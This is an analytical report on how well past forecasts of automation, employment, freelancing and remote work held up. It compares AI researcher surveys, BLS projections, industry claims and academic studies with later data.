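These dates are for when machines can do the tasks, not for when anyone loses a job. Language models could write essays by 2023, earlier than forecast. The translation forecast was about right for everyday text in widely spoken languages. The other four dates are still in the future.

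Judging the group's accuracy requires many forecast dates, because an event given even odds of happening by a certain date should miss that date half the time. The survey covered 32 abilities, and respondents expected AI to gain 20 of them within ten years, by 2026. If AI gained most of those well before the predicted dates, the group was too cautious.

Later answers moved in that direction for some abilities. *Forecasting AI Progress*, published in 2022 and based on a 2019 survey, gives 2034 instead of 2059 as the date for a machine-written novel to reach the New York Times bestseller list. The abstract of the 2016 survey gives 2049, so the date moved by 15 or 25 years, depending on which figure is used. The date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed, at 2060. When Grace repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date for machines outperforming people at every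 task moved earlier, to 2047. Since one date moved by more than a decade within a few years, any date used for planning is likely to move again.

Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Of the four individual occupations in the survey, respondents expected their own, AI research, to be automated last, in 80 to 124 years depending on region, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgery. The forecast for AI research already looks much too late. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in "TasteVal", found that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks.

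Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI specialists for a share of tasks instead of a date. Their median respondent in 2018 thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. About a year earlier, McKinsey had estimated that about half of work was automatable. The two figures use different definitions, but a gap that wide is a reason to distrust any claim about what "existing technology" can do.

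### Does profession decide the forecast?

Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers, in *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, suggest these differences are not accidental. They first analysed 485 articles about the future of work that appeared in the Belgian press from 2015 to 2021. Technology experts, the main voices in 38% of the articles, mostly talked about machines helping people. Economists talked about retraining, and writers and journalists about inequality, climate disaster and collapse. Almost every discussion of job destruction mentioned Frey and Osborne's study, usually citing its 47% figure. Only 19% of the articles gave a year for their predictions.

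They then surveyed 570 people in five groups: technology experts, economists and labour market experts, writers and journalists, policy makers, and "engaged citizens". Respondents rated seven stories about the future on a scale where 1 meant the story would never happen, 3 that it would happen in the distant future and 5 that it would happen faster than people think. Mass job destruction got 2.44 from technology experts, 2.69 from economists and 2.96 from writers.

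Personality followed a similar pattern. Technology experts were the most optimistic and most comfortable with new technology. Writers and journalists had the lowest opinion of other people and tended to think a powerful few make the important decisions. Economists felt most in control of their own lives. Dries and colleagues sum up the project as "we can predict your prediction".

Dries and colleagues' own numbers support a weaker claim. All five groups ranked retraining and human-machine cooperation as the two most likely stories. The published test statistics imply that profession accounts for about 3% of the variation in belief in job destruction and about 8% for retraining, so knowing someone's profession helps very little in guessing their forecast. Dries and colleagues also write that economists believed in retraining more than any other group, but their table puts technology experts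 and policy makers higher.

The sample is another weakness. Respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from mailing lists of Belgian chief executives and journalists, according to *Can we predict the future of work?*, an article from Esade, the business school where Rogiers works. The study shows a real tendency, but not one strong enough to dismiss a forecast because of who made it.

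The groups meant different things by "the near future". On average it was about 5 years for economists and 15 for writers, though a few extreme answers probably raised the writers' average. Answers to a poll about what will happen "soon" therefore refer to different periods.

According to IÉSEG's *The future of work*, the researchers averaged the groups' predictions into one "consensus" timeline for a popular article. Averaging helps when people's mistakes cancel out. But if the mistakes come from temperament, the average depends on how many optimists and pessimists the organisers happened to invite. The even split in the 2014 canvass has the same problem.

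### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports that generalists forecast better than specialists, and that statistical models beat both. Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and checked them over many years. The better forecasters tended to draw on many small ideas, while the weaker ones tended to explain everything with one big idea. Better-known experts also tended to be less accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts in newspaper articles and conference speeches about work, which tend to feature well-known people with one big idea.

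Tetlock's later research was more encouraging, showing that people can measure and improve forecasting skill, although expert opinion still did not guarantee accuracy. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored each of them. The best 2% in one year, whom the project called superforecasters, generally stayed ahead the next year, so their success was not just luck. Short training in probability, teamwork, and averages that gave more weight to people with good records all improved accuracy.

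Most of the tournament's questions were settled within about a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the experts in the earlier study performed close to chance on questions about five years ahead. The 2014 canvass asked about a date more than a decade away, so the tournament's success is no reason to trust the canvass.

The usual score in such tournaments is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If one treats the canvass's 48% as a probability and accepts that the net job loss did not happen, it scores 0.23, only slightly better than answering 50%.

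The polls of the time also didn't score each person and give more weight to those who had been right, which is what made the tournaments useful. Only the 2016 survey of AI researchers would allow this. Grace and colleagues pointed out that the abilities expected within a decade would provide evidence "about the reliability of individual experts", and that decade ended in 2026.

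## Forecasts built on employment trends

After most target years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares its ten-year projections with what happened, whereas the pollsters of 2014 rarely checked their respondents' predictions. In December 2015, BLS published its projections for 2014 to 2024, covering 819 occupations. It expected 602 of them to grow and 217 to shrink, and total employment to rise from 150.5 million jobs to 160.3 million.

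### Six steps from population to occupation

BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, describes the calculation.

1. **Labour force.** BLS starts from the Census Bureau's population projection and estimates, for each age, sex and ethnic group, the share of people who will be working or looking for work. It gets these shares by extending past trends. In 2015 it expected the overall share, called the participation rate, to fall from 62.9% to 60.9% as the population aged, so the labour force would grow by only 7.8 million people.
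2. **Economic growth.** BLS feeds the labour force into a commercial model of the American economy. It makes the model reach full employment in the final year, because it does not try to predict recessions. For 2014 to 2024 this gave growth of 2.2% a year.
3. **Demand.** BLS divides the economy's total spending between consumers, firms, government and foreign buyers, and then between products, using past relationships between spending, incomes and prices. If a shop adds $10 to the price of a $20 sweater, BLS counts $10 of demand for textiles and $10 for retailing.
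4. **Industry output.** Industries also buy from one another, so demand for cars creates demand for steel. BLS uses tables of these purchases to work out how much each industry must produce.
5. **Industry employment.** BLS estimates how many workers each industry needs for that output, given wages, prices and a time trend that stands for technological change.
6. **Occupational mix.** BLS knows what share of each industry's workers belongs to each occupation. Analysts adjust these shares for technology, outsourcing and reorganisation, multiply them by the industry's projected employment, and add up the results across industries.

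BLS used mail carriers as an example because they all work in one industry. It expected Postal Service employment to fall by 27.8% as people sent fewer letters. If carriers had kept the same share of postal jobs, their number would have fallen from 297,400 to about 214,700. BLS projected 219,400, a fall of 26.2%, which implies that their share of postal jobs would rise by about 2%.

Most occupations are spread over several industries, so an occupation can shrink even if no employer changes how it works. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, gives a simple example. Suppose manufacturing employs half of all workers, half of manufacturing workers are on the production line, and services employ no production workers. Production workers are then 25% of the workforce. If manufacturing shrinks to 20% of employment, their share falls to 10%, even though every factory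 has the same mix of staff as before.

The mix of occupations within an industry can also change. BLS expected employment in local schools to grow by 4.8%, but it expected the number of cooks in them to fall by 8.9% because more schools would hire outside caterers.

All six steps depend on past relationships continuing. Analysts can depart from a trend in the last step, but BLS does so cautiously. In its latest projections, for 2025 to 2035, BLS still assumes that technology will change at a pace in line with past experience.

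### What the projections are for

BLS (2015) calls its figures projections instead of forecasts because it does not intend them to predict exact outcomes. Their main purpose is to help people choose careers, so they should get the long-run direction right and rank industries reasonably well, even if the exact numbers are wrong. In its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, BLS similarly advises users to look at the direction and relative size of changes instead of the precise values.

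The advice is sensible, but BLS still publishes a figure like 219,400 mail carriers without a range, and a careers adviser could easily mistake it for more than a rough guess.

A correct projection of decline can also mislead someone choosing a career, because a shrinking occupation may still hire a lot of people. BLS expected 9.8 million openings from employment growth between 2014 and 2024, and 35.3 million from people retiring or leaving their occupation.

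### How the 2014–24 projections turned out

Employment grew by 12.9%, almost twice the 6.5% that BLS had projected, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. That can only be part of the explanation, because BLS had already assumed full employment in 2024. Its labour force projection was probably a larger source of error. Employment and unemployment figures for 2025 imply a participation rate of about 62.4%, compared with the 60.9% that BLS had expected for 2024. BLS has not evaluated its labour force and economic growth projections for this round.

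Some earlier projections were too high and others too low. The table below compares the three rounds for which BLS has published evaluations by occupation since 2020. BLS made the 2008–18 projections during a recession and expected a faster recovery than occurred. Employment grew faster than projected in 2012–22, according to the BLS evaluation. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that the agency did not evaluate the 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic.

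| | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected employment growth | 10.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Actual employment growth | 6.7% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Direction right | 78% | 77% | 86% |
| Error in the mix of detailed occupations, BLS | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Error if the mix had stayed the same | 15.8 | 17.8 | 21.1 |

BLS got the direction right for 86% of occupational groups in the latest round. Only four of the 22 major groups shrank, so a forecast that every group would grow would have been right for 82% of them. In the two earlier rounds, BLS also checked whether it had identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole. It was right 52% of the time for 2008–18, barely better than chance, and 67% of the time for 2012–22.

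The last two rows of the table show how well BLS projected the mix of jobs. For each occupation, BLS takes the difference between its projected and actual share of total employment, in percentage points, and adds up the differences. It compares the total with the error of a naive model in which every occupation keeps its original share. The naive model's error equals the amount the mix changed. For 2014–24 the mix changed by 21.1 points and BLS's projection was off by 19.6, so BLS anticipated only about 7% of the change. It did better for the 22 major groups, with an error of 9.6 points against the naive model's 11.5.

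The BLS projections were more accurate than the naive model for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345, so they had some skill, but much less than the 86% suggests.

The original projections and their published errors together show where the major groups ended up. The table gives each group's share of total employment, with the last column calculated from BLS's figures.

| Occupational group | 2014 | Projected for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
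|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 6.1% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Sales | 10.2% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 15.1% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Production | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The projection for healthcare practitioners was almost exact, perhaps because an ageing population is relatively easy to predict. The errors for sales and office work were much larger. BLS expected sales jobs to grow by 5% and office jobs by 2%, but the shares imply that they fell by roughly 6% and 3%. The error for management was the largest of any group. Some of that error may come from changes in surveys and job classifications, which BLS says make occupations hard to compare over time.

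One apparent failure is probably due to how jobs were classified. BLS expected healthcare support to be the fastest-growing group, at 23%, but its share of employment barely moved, while personal care grew faster than projected. Home health aides were in the first group and personal care aides in the second, although their jobs are very similar and BLS now counts them together. Combined, the two groups rose from 6.8% of employment to 7.4%, compared with a projected 7.5%.

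### The largest misses by industry

BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that BLS correctly projected whether employment would rise or fall in 69% of the 16 major sectors. It expected manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government to lose jobs, but all four gained them. It expected mining to grow slightly, but mining shrank. Mining seems to have been the only sector that did, so predicting growth for every sector would have been right more often.

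BLS was further off for some sectors than for others:

- Mining had 586,000 jobs in 2024 instead of 924,000, so the projection was 58% too high.
- Transportation and warehousing had 6.7 million jobs instead of 4.8 million, so the projection was 28% too low. This was the largest miss in number of jobs.
- The federal government had 3.0 million jobs instead of 2.35 million, 22% more than BLS projected relative to the outcome. It includes the Postal Service, so the steep decline in the mail carrier example may not have happened either.

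Turning points are hard to forecast, as BLS projections for mining illustrate. In the projection rounds ending in 2006, 2008 and 2010, BLS missed the sector's recovery, which came from higher oil prices and fracking. In the 2014–24 round, it missed the decline that followed.

Employment in transportation and warehousing grew more than BLS projected, the opposite of the error that people worried about automation would expect. BLS had written that warehouse technology might replace some of the workers who move freight. The OECD's explanation for job growth, that cheaper goods lead people to buy more, may apply here too. Handel's article for BLS gives warehouses as an example and adds that the effect lasts only while demand keeps growing. The industry figures don't show how much of the growth came from this effect and how much from the pandemic.

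The BLS projection of total nonfarm employment was 6.0% too low, while the naive model's was 13.0% too low. But the naive model was a weak benchmark because, for industries, it is a straight line fitted to the previous ten years, which included the worst recession in decades. A later starting year would have made it more accurate, as with the simple trends for the number of people in work.

### Official projections and the Oxford scores

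Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared BLS's 2010 projections with Frey and Osborne's automation scores. He sorted workers into 100 occupational groups and calculated how each group's share of the workforce changed between 2010 and 2019, so the pandemic did not affect the results. The BLS projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in these changes, the automation scores for 18.5%, and an index of how easily jobs could move abroad for 6.5%. The BLS projections and automation scores together accounted for 33.9%.

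The Oxford scores and the BLS projections were each right about some occupations that the other got wrong. The Oxford scores were right about telemarketers, whose number BLS had expected in 2010 to grow by 7%. BLS was right about personal care aides, which it expected in 2015 to add 458,100 jobs in ten years, more than any other occupation.

Atalay's formula for combining the two is

growth in share = 0.087 + 0.880 × (BLS projection) − 0.160 × (automation probability).

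If BLS expects an occupation's share to grow by 10%, the formula gives growth over nine years of 15.9% when the automation probability is 0.1 and 3.1% when it is 0.9. Atalay fitted the formula to the same decade he used to judge it, so it would probably do worse on a new one.

Coelli and Borland found that the same scores accounted for about 1% of the variation from 2010. That is far below the 18.5%, probably mainly because their occupational groups were smaller. They used about 700 detailed occupations, and Atalay notes that every measure predicts less well at that level. Chance events in small occupations partly cancel out in larger groups. Atalay also found that the Oxford scores correlate strongly (0.79) with a measure of routine work. He did not test whether the scores add anything to that measure, but Coelli and Borland found that they add very little.

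### Does BLS underestimate change?

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, the number of data scientists grew by 553%, against a projected 23%, even though there were early signs of demand. BLS also wrongly expected retail sales jobs to hold steady, when they were about to decline, and the long decline in secretary jobs to level off. Heppner considers the healthcare projections accurate.

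Data scientists are an extreme case and are difficult to measure. The occupation did not have its own code in the official classification until the 2018 revision, so any earlier count depends on how one divides older categories.

Atalay's results support the general finding, however. They imply that actual growth rates were spread about 2.1 times as widely as the projected ones in the 2010s, and 2.3 times as widely in the 2000s. (This comes from dividing the slope of his best-fitting line by the correlation. For the 2010s, that is 1.079 divided by 0.506.)

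The slope of 1.079 means that when BLS projected 10 points more growth for one occupation than for another, the actual difference averaged about 11 points. Doubling every projection would therefore have made the errors larger. A forecaster who can foresee only a quarter of the variation in outcomes should publish projections that vary less than the outcomes do, just as a weather forecast for a day next month should stay close to the seasonal average.

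In sales and office work, by contrast, BLS expected established declines to slow or reverse, and they did not. It had reasoned that shops would compete with online sellers by focusing on customer service and would therefore hire more retail staff. Heppner recommends that BLS require strong reasons before departing from a trend, publish uncertainty ranges, and pay more attention to the largest occupations. The ranges would be the most useful change, because readers of the 2015 tables could not tell that the healthcare forecast was fairly safe and the retail forecast was not.

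### The British equivalent

In Britain, the University of Warwick's Institute for Employment Research and the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics produced *Working Futures 2014–2024* for the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body that the government has since closed. Like the American method, theirs went from an economic model to industries and then to occupations. They projected about 1.8 million more jobs over the decade.

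The number of people in work in Britain rose by 3.4 million between 2014 and 2025. The projection was clearly too low, like the American one, although the comparison is not exact because one person can have two jobs and the period is a year longer than the projection's. Britain does not seem to have an official scorecard by occupation like the one BLS publishes, and a 2020 change to its occupational classification makes it difficult for anyone else to produce one.

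### Autor's case for the jobs that would remain

David Autor, one of the economists behind the older theory about routine work, also used past employment data, but to explain which jobs survive rather than to project numbers. He set out his argument in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). The paradox, which he named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that people know more than they can tell. They can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognise a bird from a glimpse, write a persuasive paragraph or come up with a hypothesis without being able to fully explain how. Programmers could not write rules for tasks that nobody could explain, so Autor expected those tasks to be hard to automate.

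Autor saw two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings, as when they lay out a warehouse for robots, or they can let the machine learn from examples instead of following rules. He took machine learning seriously but thought its results at the time ranged from uncannily accurate to baffling.

He also argued that automating some of a job's tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. His best-known example was bank tellers, whose number rose slightly between 1980 and 2010 even as cash machines became widespread, because branches became cheaper to run and tellers spent more time selling and dealing with customers. He therefore expected many middle-skill jobs, such as those of medical technicians, electricians and plumbers, to persist if they combined routine technical tasks with judgement or personal contact. He also expected that the middle of the labour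 market would not keep shrinking indefinitely.

Autor gave no numbers or dates, so his forecast can be scored only on the direction of change and the kinds of job. On those he did fairly well up to 2022. In the BLS evaluation, construction trades rose slightly as a share of employment between 2014 and 2024, and installation and repair work held steady. But the older middle-skill jobs kept declining, and the combined share of production and office work fell by almost three percentage points. Tellers also stopped being a good example. BLS expected their number to fall from 520,500 in 2014 to 480,500 in 2024, but it fell below 400,000.

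For work done in words, language models have since undermined the first part of the argument, because they learn from examples and nobody has to write down the rules of a persuasive paragraph. The October 2026 tests of AI research suggest that generating hypotheses is no longer a safe example either. The argument has held up better for physical work. BLS currently lists maids, firefighters and dental hygienists among the occupations least exposed to AI.

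In 2015, BLS expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow by 28.7% in ten years because more people in the United States would not speak English. Employment in the occupation had been growing but has since declined. Causes other than language models may have contributed.

The second part of Autor's argument does not depend on which tasks machines can do. If a model drafts a paragraph, the person who knows what the client needs may become more valuable, or the firm may need fewer such people. Employment in the occupations where AI is most applicable was consistent with Autor's view until it peaked in 2023.

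## Predictions about freelancing, remote work and the office

BLS projects how many people will work in each occupation, but not whether they will have an employer or go to an office. Some of the best-known forecasts on those questions came from companies with a commercial interest in the answer, including a freelancing website, a software firm and a property adviser. Government surveys cover both subjects, so these forecasts should be easier to check than claims about robots, but the companies often defined "freelancer" much more broadly than official statistics do.

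### Forecasts of a freelance majority

Intuit sells accounting and tax software to small businesses and the self-employed. In 2015 it estimated that contingent workers (roughly, people without a permanent job) had grown from 17% to 36% of the American workforce in 25 years, and it forecast 43% by 2020. Alex Chriss, an Intuit vice president, was less definite in an interview, saying the share "could be 40%" by 2020 and might even reach 50%, according to *Intuit*, an article on the freelancing website Fiverr.

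Chriss put the share at 6% in 1989, while the 2015 forecast implies 17% in about 1990. The share can't have almost tripled in a year, so the two figures must count different people. By Intuit's own figures, the share had risen by about 0.8 percentage points a year, but it would have had to rise by 1.4 points a year to reach the forecast 43% by 2020.

Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers, and the Freelancers Union, which represents independent workers, made a bolder forecast. They had commissioned an annual survey since 2014, and *Freelancing in America* (2017) projected that most American workers would be freelancers by 2027, with 86.5 million freelancers and 83.4 million other workers.

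The table shows that projection alongside the earlier surveys, reported in Freelancers Union's *53 Million Americans Now Freelance, New Study Finds* (2014), an Upwork press release (2015) and Freelancers Union's *55 million ways to leave your day job* (2016). The 2026 figure comes from O'Bannon's *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* (2026), an article for accountants, and may not be strictly comparable.

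| Year | Freelancers | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 53.0m | 34% |
| 2015 | 53.7m | 34% |
| 2016 | 55.0m | 35% |
| 2017 | 57.3m | 36% |
| 2026, as reported in August | 64m | 38% |
| 2027, forecast made in 2017 | 86.5m | 51% |

The forecast would need more than 22 million extra freelancers within about a year, so it will almost certainly fail.

Upwork's *Freelancers predicted to become the U.S. workforce majority within a decade* (2017) bases its projection on the previous year's growth rate. The number of freelancers grew by 4.2% between 2016 and 2017, and growth at that rate would bring it to about 86 million in 2027. But growth had averaged only 2.6% a year since 2014. At that rate, there would be about 74 million freelancers in 2027, or 44% of the expected workforce, and they would not become a majority until about 2034.

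The one-year increase of 2.3 million workers that Upwork projected forward for a decade may have been sampling error. The 2017 survey covered 6,000 people and had a margin of error of 1.27 percentage points, or about 2 million workers. If the 2016 survey was a similar size, the margin of error on the difference between the two is nearly 3 million, which is larger than the increase.

In 2014 CBRE wrote that "more than 45%" of the American workforce was already contingent and that the trend was spreading to other regions, but it did not forecast a figure. Its footnote cites the first Freelancers Union survey, whose headline figure was 34%. If CBRE meant that figure, it overstated it by about a third.

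### How the definition produces the headline

The Freelancers Union and Upwork defined a freelancer as anyone who had done supplemental, temporary, project-based or contract-based work in the previous 12 months, so a teacher with a permanent job who tutored for pay on a few weekends would count. Their forecast therefore meant that most workers would do some freelance work in 2027, not that most would make a living from it.

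BLS uses "contingent" much more narrowly, for jobs that are temporary or that the worker does not expect to last. It counts contractors and agency staff separately, as "alternative work arrangements", because many of them expect their work to continue for years. Both counts cover only a person's main job.

These choices of definition matter more than any trend. PBS's *No boss, no office, no problem! The rise of the freelance workforce* (2014) cites a government audit from about a decade earlier that found 42.6 million contingent workers, roughly 30% of all workers at the time. The BLS figure for 2005 was 4.1%. The following table shows how much the share can vary within a few years when only the definition changes.

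| Who counts | Year | Share of American workers |
|---|---|---|
| People in temporary jobs, narrowest BLS definition | 2017 | 1.3% |
| People in temporary jobs, broadest BLS definition | 2017 | 3.8% |
| Contractors, on-call workers, agency temps and contract-firm staff, main job only | 2017 | 10.1% |
| "Independent contractors" in the Freelancers Union survey | 2014 | 13.5% |
| Anyone who freelanced in the past year | 2017 | 36% |
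| Part-time, temporary, contract and self-employed workers together | about 2015 | 40% |

The 40% in the last row comes from government research that the Fiverr article compares with Intuit's figures. Under that research's definition, the forecast of 40% by 2020 had already come true when Chriss made it. The definition includes permanent part-time employees, such as some supermarket cashiers, whom few readers would think of as part of the freelance economy.

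The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, makes the main objection to the surveys in *Despite Freelancers Union/Upwork claim, freelancing is not becoming Americans' main source*. It argues that the surveys cannot show a change in how people make a living, because they count anyone with any freelance income. Only one of the five categories in the survey, independent contractors, consisted of people who mainly supported themselves through self-employment. According to the institute's press release, their number fell by 1.8 million between 2014 and 2015, while the overall freelance share rose only from 34.0% to 34.2%.

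By 2016 independent contractors made up 35% of the freelancers, or about 12% of the workforce. Another 53% were either moonlighters, who had a regular job and freelanced on the side, or "diversified workers", who combined several sources of income.

The official definitions have critics too. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Well Are Independent Workers Prepared for Retirement?* (2019) notes that a survey of main jobs misses people who freelance on top of a job, and that the questions may not prompt someone who sells crafts online or walks the neighbours' dogs to mention it. Private surveys capture such work, but their results differ. The Gig Economy Data Hub's *How many gig workers are there?* estimates that 42 million or more people did some gig work in 2025, well below the 64 million in O'Bannon's article, and that fewer than half of them depend on it for their main income.

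### The official count from 2005 to 2023

BLS collects its figures through the Contingent Work Supplement, a set of extra questions in its monthly household survey. The table gives the results for people's main jobs as a percentage of all employed people. The figures come from BLS's *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024), except for the 2023 total, which comes from BLS's *Employed people with alternative and traditional work arrangements by contingent status*.

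| | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent (temporary) jobs | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Independent contractors, including freelancers | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| On-call workers | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Temporary agency workers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Staff of contract firms | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Any of the last four | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The figures barely changed over 18 years, despite the rise of Uber, a pandemic and much talk about the gig economy. A forecast that repeated the 2005 figures would have been more accurate than any of the companies' forecasts.

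In 2023 BLS also asked about second jobs for the first time, which answers part of the criticism. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), 8.4 million people had more than one job, and about 2.4 million of the second jobs were in one of the four alternative arrangements. Counting these along with main jobs raises the share from 10.1% to 11.6% at most. The remaining gap with the 38% figure must come from other differences, such as asking about one week instead of a whole year, and from side work that people don't think of as a job.

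CBRE also thought that young people in many countries preferred contingent work as a lifestyle, and Upwork reported that 47% of working millennials freelanced. In the 2023 BLS survey, only 2.2% of workers aged 16 to 24 were independent contractors, compared with 11.5% of those aged 55 and over. Young workers were more likely than older ones to hold temporary jobs, but 45% of temporary workers of all ages would have preferred a permanent job. In contrast, 80% of contractors wanted to stay contractors.

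CBRE's interviewees expected crowdsourced freelancing to account for as much job growth as corporations would. The number of Americans in work grew by about 8.5 million between the 2017 and 2023 surveys, and independent contractors made up roughly 1.3 million, or 15%, of that increase. Few of those contractors are likely to have been the online freelancers the interviewees had in mind, since contracting is also common in construction, property and personal services.

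BLS repeated the survey in May 2025 and planned another round for July 2026, according to a Federal Register notice (2026), so a check closer to 2027 should be possible.

### The academic estimate that came down

Academics also overestimated the growth. BLS ran no Contingent Work Supplement between 2005 and 2017, so the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger put nearly the same questions to an online panel in late 2015. *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger, 2019) reported that the share of workers in alternative arrangements had risen from 10.7% to as much as 15.8% in ten years. That was far less than the companies were claiming, but it would still have been a very large change. The 2017 BLS survey then showed a slight fall from 2005, to 10.1%.

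Katz and Krueger went back to their data to find out why. In *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), they cut their estimate of the increase between 2005 and 2015 from 5 percentage points to between 1 and 2, and gave three main reasons.

1. **The panel contained too many people with several jobs.** They made up 13.1% of the sample even after weighting, compared with 5.2% in the government's monthly survey, and such people are more likely to be contractors. Correcting for this alone lowered the estimate from 15.8% to 13.7%.
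2. **Different people answered the questions.** Everyone on the panel answered for themselves. In the government survey about half the answers come from another member of the household, who may not know that a spouse is technically a contractor.
3. **The labour market was in a different state.** Unemployment was 5.0% when they ran their survey and 4.3% in May 2017. When jobs are easier to find, fewer people settle for contract work.

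Their sample was also small, with 2,194 workers compared with about 46,000 in the 2017 government survey, and it seems to have represented older people poorly. Among those aged 55 to 75, the corrected share was still 7 percentage points higher than the official one.

Like Upwork, Katz and Krueger mistook a difference between two surveys for a real change. But they had copied the official questions closely, so the next official survey could show that they were wrong, and they published the correction themselves. The 43% figure and the predicted 2027 majority had no comparable test or correction.

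In Katz and Krueger's revised paper, tax returns reporting income from an unincorporated business rose from 12.9% of total employment in 2000 to 16.6% in 2016, while the share of workers who told the government survey that they were self-employed without a company fell from 7.5% to 6.3%. Katz and Krueger found that most of the new tax returns involved small sums that supplemented other income. The companies were therefore probably right that side work had grown, but wrong to treat this as the decline of the ordinary job.

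Estimates of how many people work through apps also depend on the definition. Atkins, Brummet and Johnson (2026), in *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, estimate that 1.6% of adults (roughly 4 million people) did such work as their main job in the past week, while 4.4% (roughly 12 million) did some of it in the past six months. Intuit forecast in 2015 that 7.6 million people would work in the "on-demand economy" by 2020, and whether that was too high or too low depends on the count used.

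### Remote work: the forecasts

Forecasts of remote work came before those of mass freelancing and were at first no more accurate. In 2010 Intuit and the research firm Emergent Research published a ten-year outlook predicting that cloud computing would bring "the end of the brick-and-mortar office" by 2020. In a 2014 poll at London Business School's Global Leadership Summit, about a third of business leaders expected more than half of their full-time staff to be working remotely by 2020.

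Expectations were more modest in CBRE's focus groups of office workers in their twenties, where most saw home working as something for one or two days a week, in addition to a main workplace. Participants in Hong Kong were strongly against it because they lived in crowded homes with their extended families, and some stayed late at the office to get away. Those in Japan also had small homes, but they had long commutes and did not object. They saw their managers as the obstacle, because bosses rewarded presence instead of results. One said her boss had told her she could work flexible hours as long as she was in by nine and did not leave before five.

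### The trial at Ctrip

The strongest academic evidence of the time came from an experiment on staff at Ctrip, a large Chinese travel agency. Nicholas Bloom, James Liang, John Roberts and Zhichun Jenny Ying published the results in 2015 as *Does Working from Home Work?* Liang was Ctrip's co-founder and chairman, which helps explain how the experiment came about.

Ctrip asked employees of its Shanghai call centre whether they wanted to work from home four days a week, and about half volunteered. To qualify, they needed at least six months' service, a broadband connection and a room of their own. Ctrip then split the 249 who qualified by lottery. Those with even-numbered birthdays worked from home for nine months, while the rest stayed in the office as a control group. Both groups used the same software, did the same work and had the same managers, so any difference in results should have come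 from the location.

The home workers' performance rose by 13%. About 9 points of this came from more minutes on the phone per shift, because they took fewer breaks and sick days, and about 4 points came from more calls per minute. They were also half as likely to quit. But they were less likely to be promoted than office workers who performed equally well, and many felt lonely. When the trial ended and Ctrip let everyone choose where to work, more than half of the participants switched between home and office. The gain from home working then rose to 22%, probably because the people who stayed at home were those it suited.

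This was a far better test than any opinion poll, but it covered only volunteers doing call-centre work, which is easy to measure and needs little cooperation with colleagues. Bloom and two colleagues later ran a trial at the same company, by then called Trip.com, with about 1,600 graduate employees in jobs such as engineering, marketing and finance. Working from home two days a week made no measurable difference to their performance, but cut resignations by a third. For this kind of work, the case for working partly from home is therefore based on keeping staff rather than raising output.

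The 2015 paper did not forecast how many people would work from home, or when. Few employers quickly adopted the practice, even though the paper's results suggested that an employer could get 13% more work from staff by sending them home. In the American census survey, the share of people who worked mainly from home rose only from about 4.5% in 2014 to 5.7% in 2019.

### A forecast that came true by accident

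The share of American workers who worked mainly from home rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 17.9% in 2021, according to *The Changing Nature of Work*, a 2026 collection of research papers. At the pace of the previous five years, that increase would have taken about half a century. In May 2020, 35.4% of American workers had recently worked remotely because of the pandemic.

Those figures count people, whereas Barrero, Bloom and Davis, who have surveyed Americans about home working since 2020, measure the share of paid full days worked at home. By their estimates, that share was about 7% in 2019, around 60% in the spring of 2020, and a little over a quarter in 2025. The 2025 share is equivalent to just over one day in a five-day week, though this average mixes people who never work at home with others who always do.

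About 30% of workers in Britain work mainly or partly from home, roughly double the share before the pandemic, according to time-use diaries that Foliano, Riley and Brown analyse in the 2026 collection. The current share has been stable since 2022. American firms do not seem to be planning a general return to the office either, judging by a government survey of more than 150,000 of them in late 2024 and early 2025.

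The business leaders polled in 2014 were wrong when judged against 2019, the fairest test. Even in May 2020, the national share of people working remotely was well below half, though the leaders' own firms probably had more office staff than average. People who expected better technology to move work out of the office by 2020 were right that work would move but wrong about what would trigger it.

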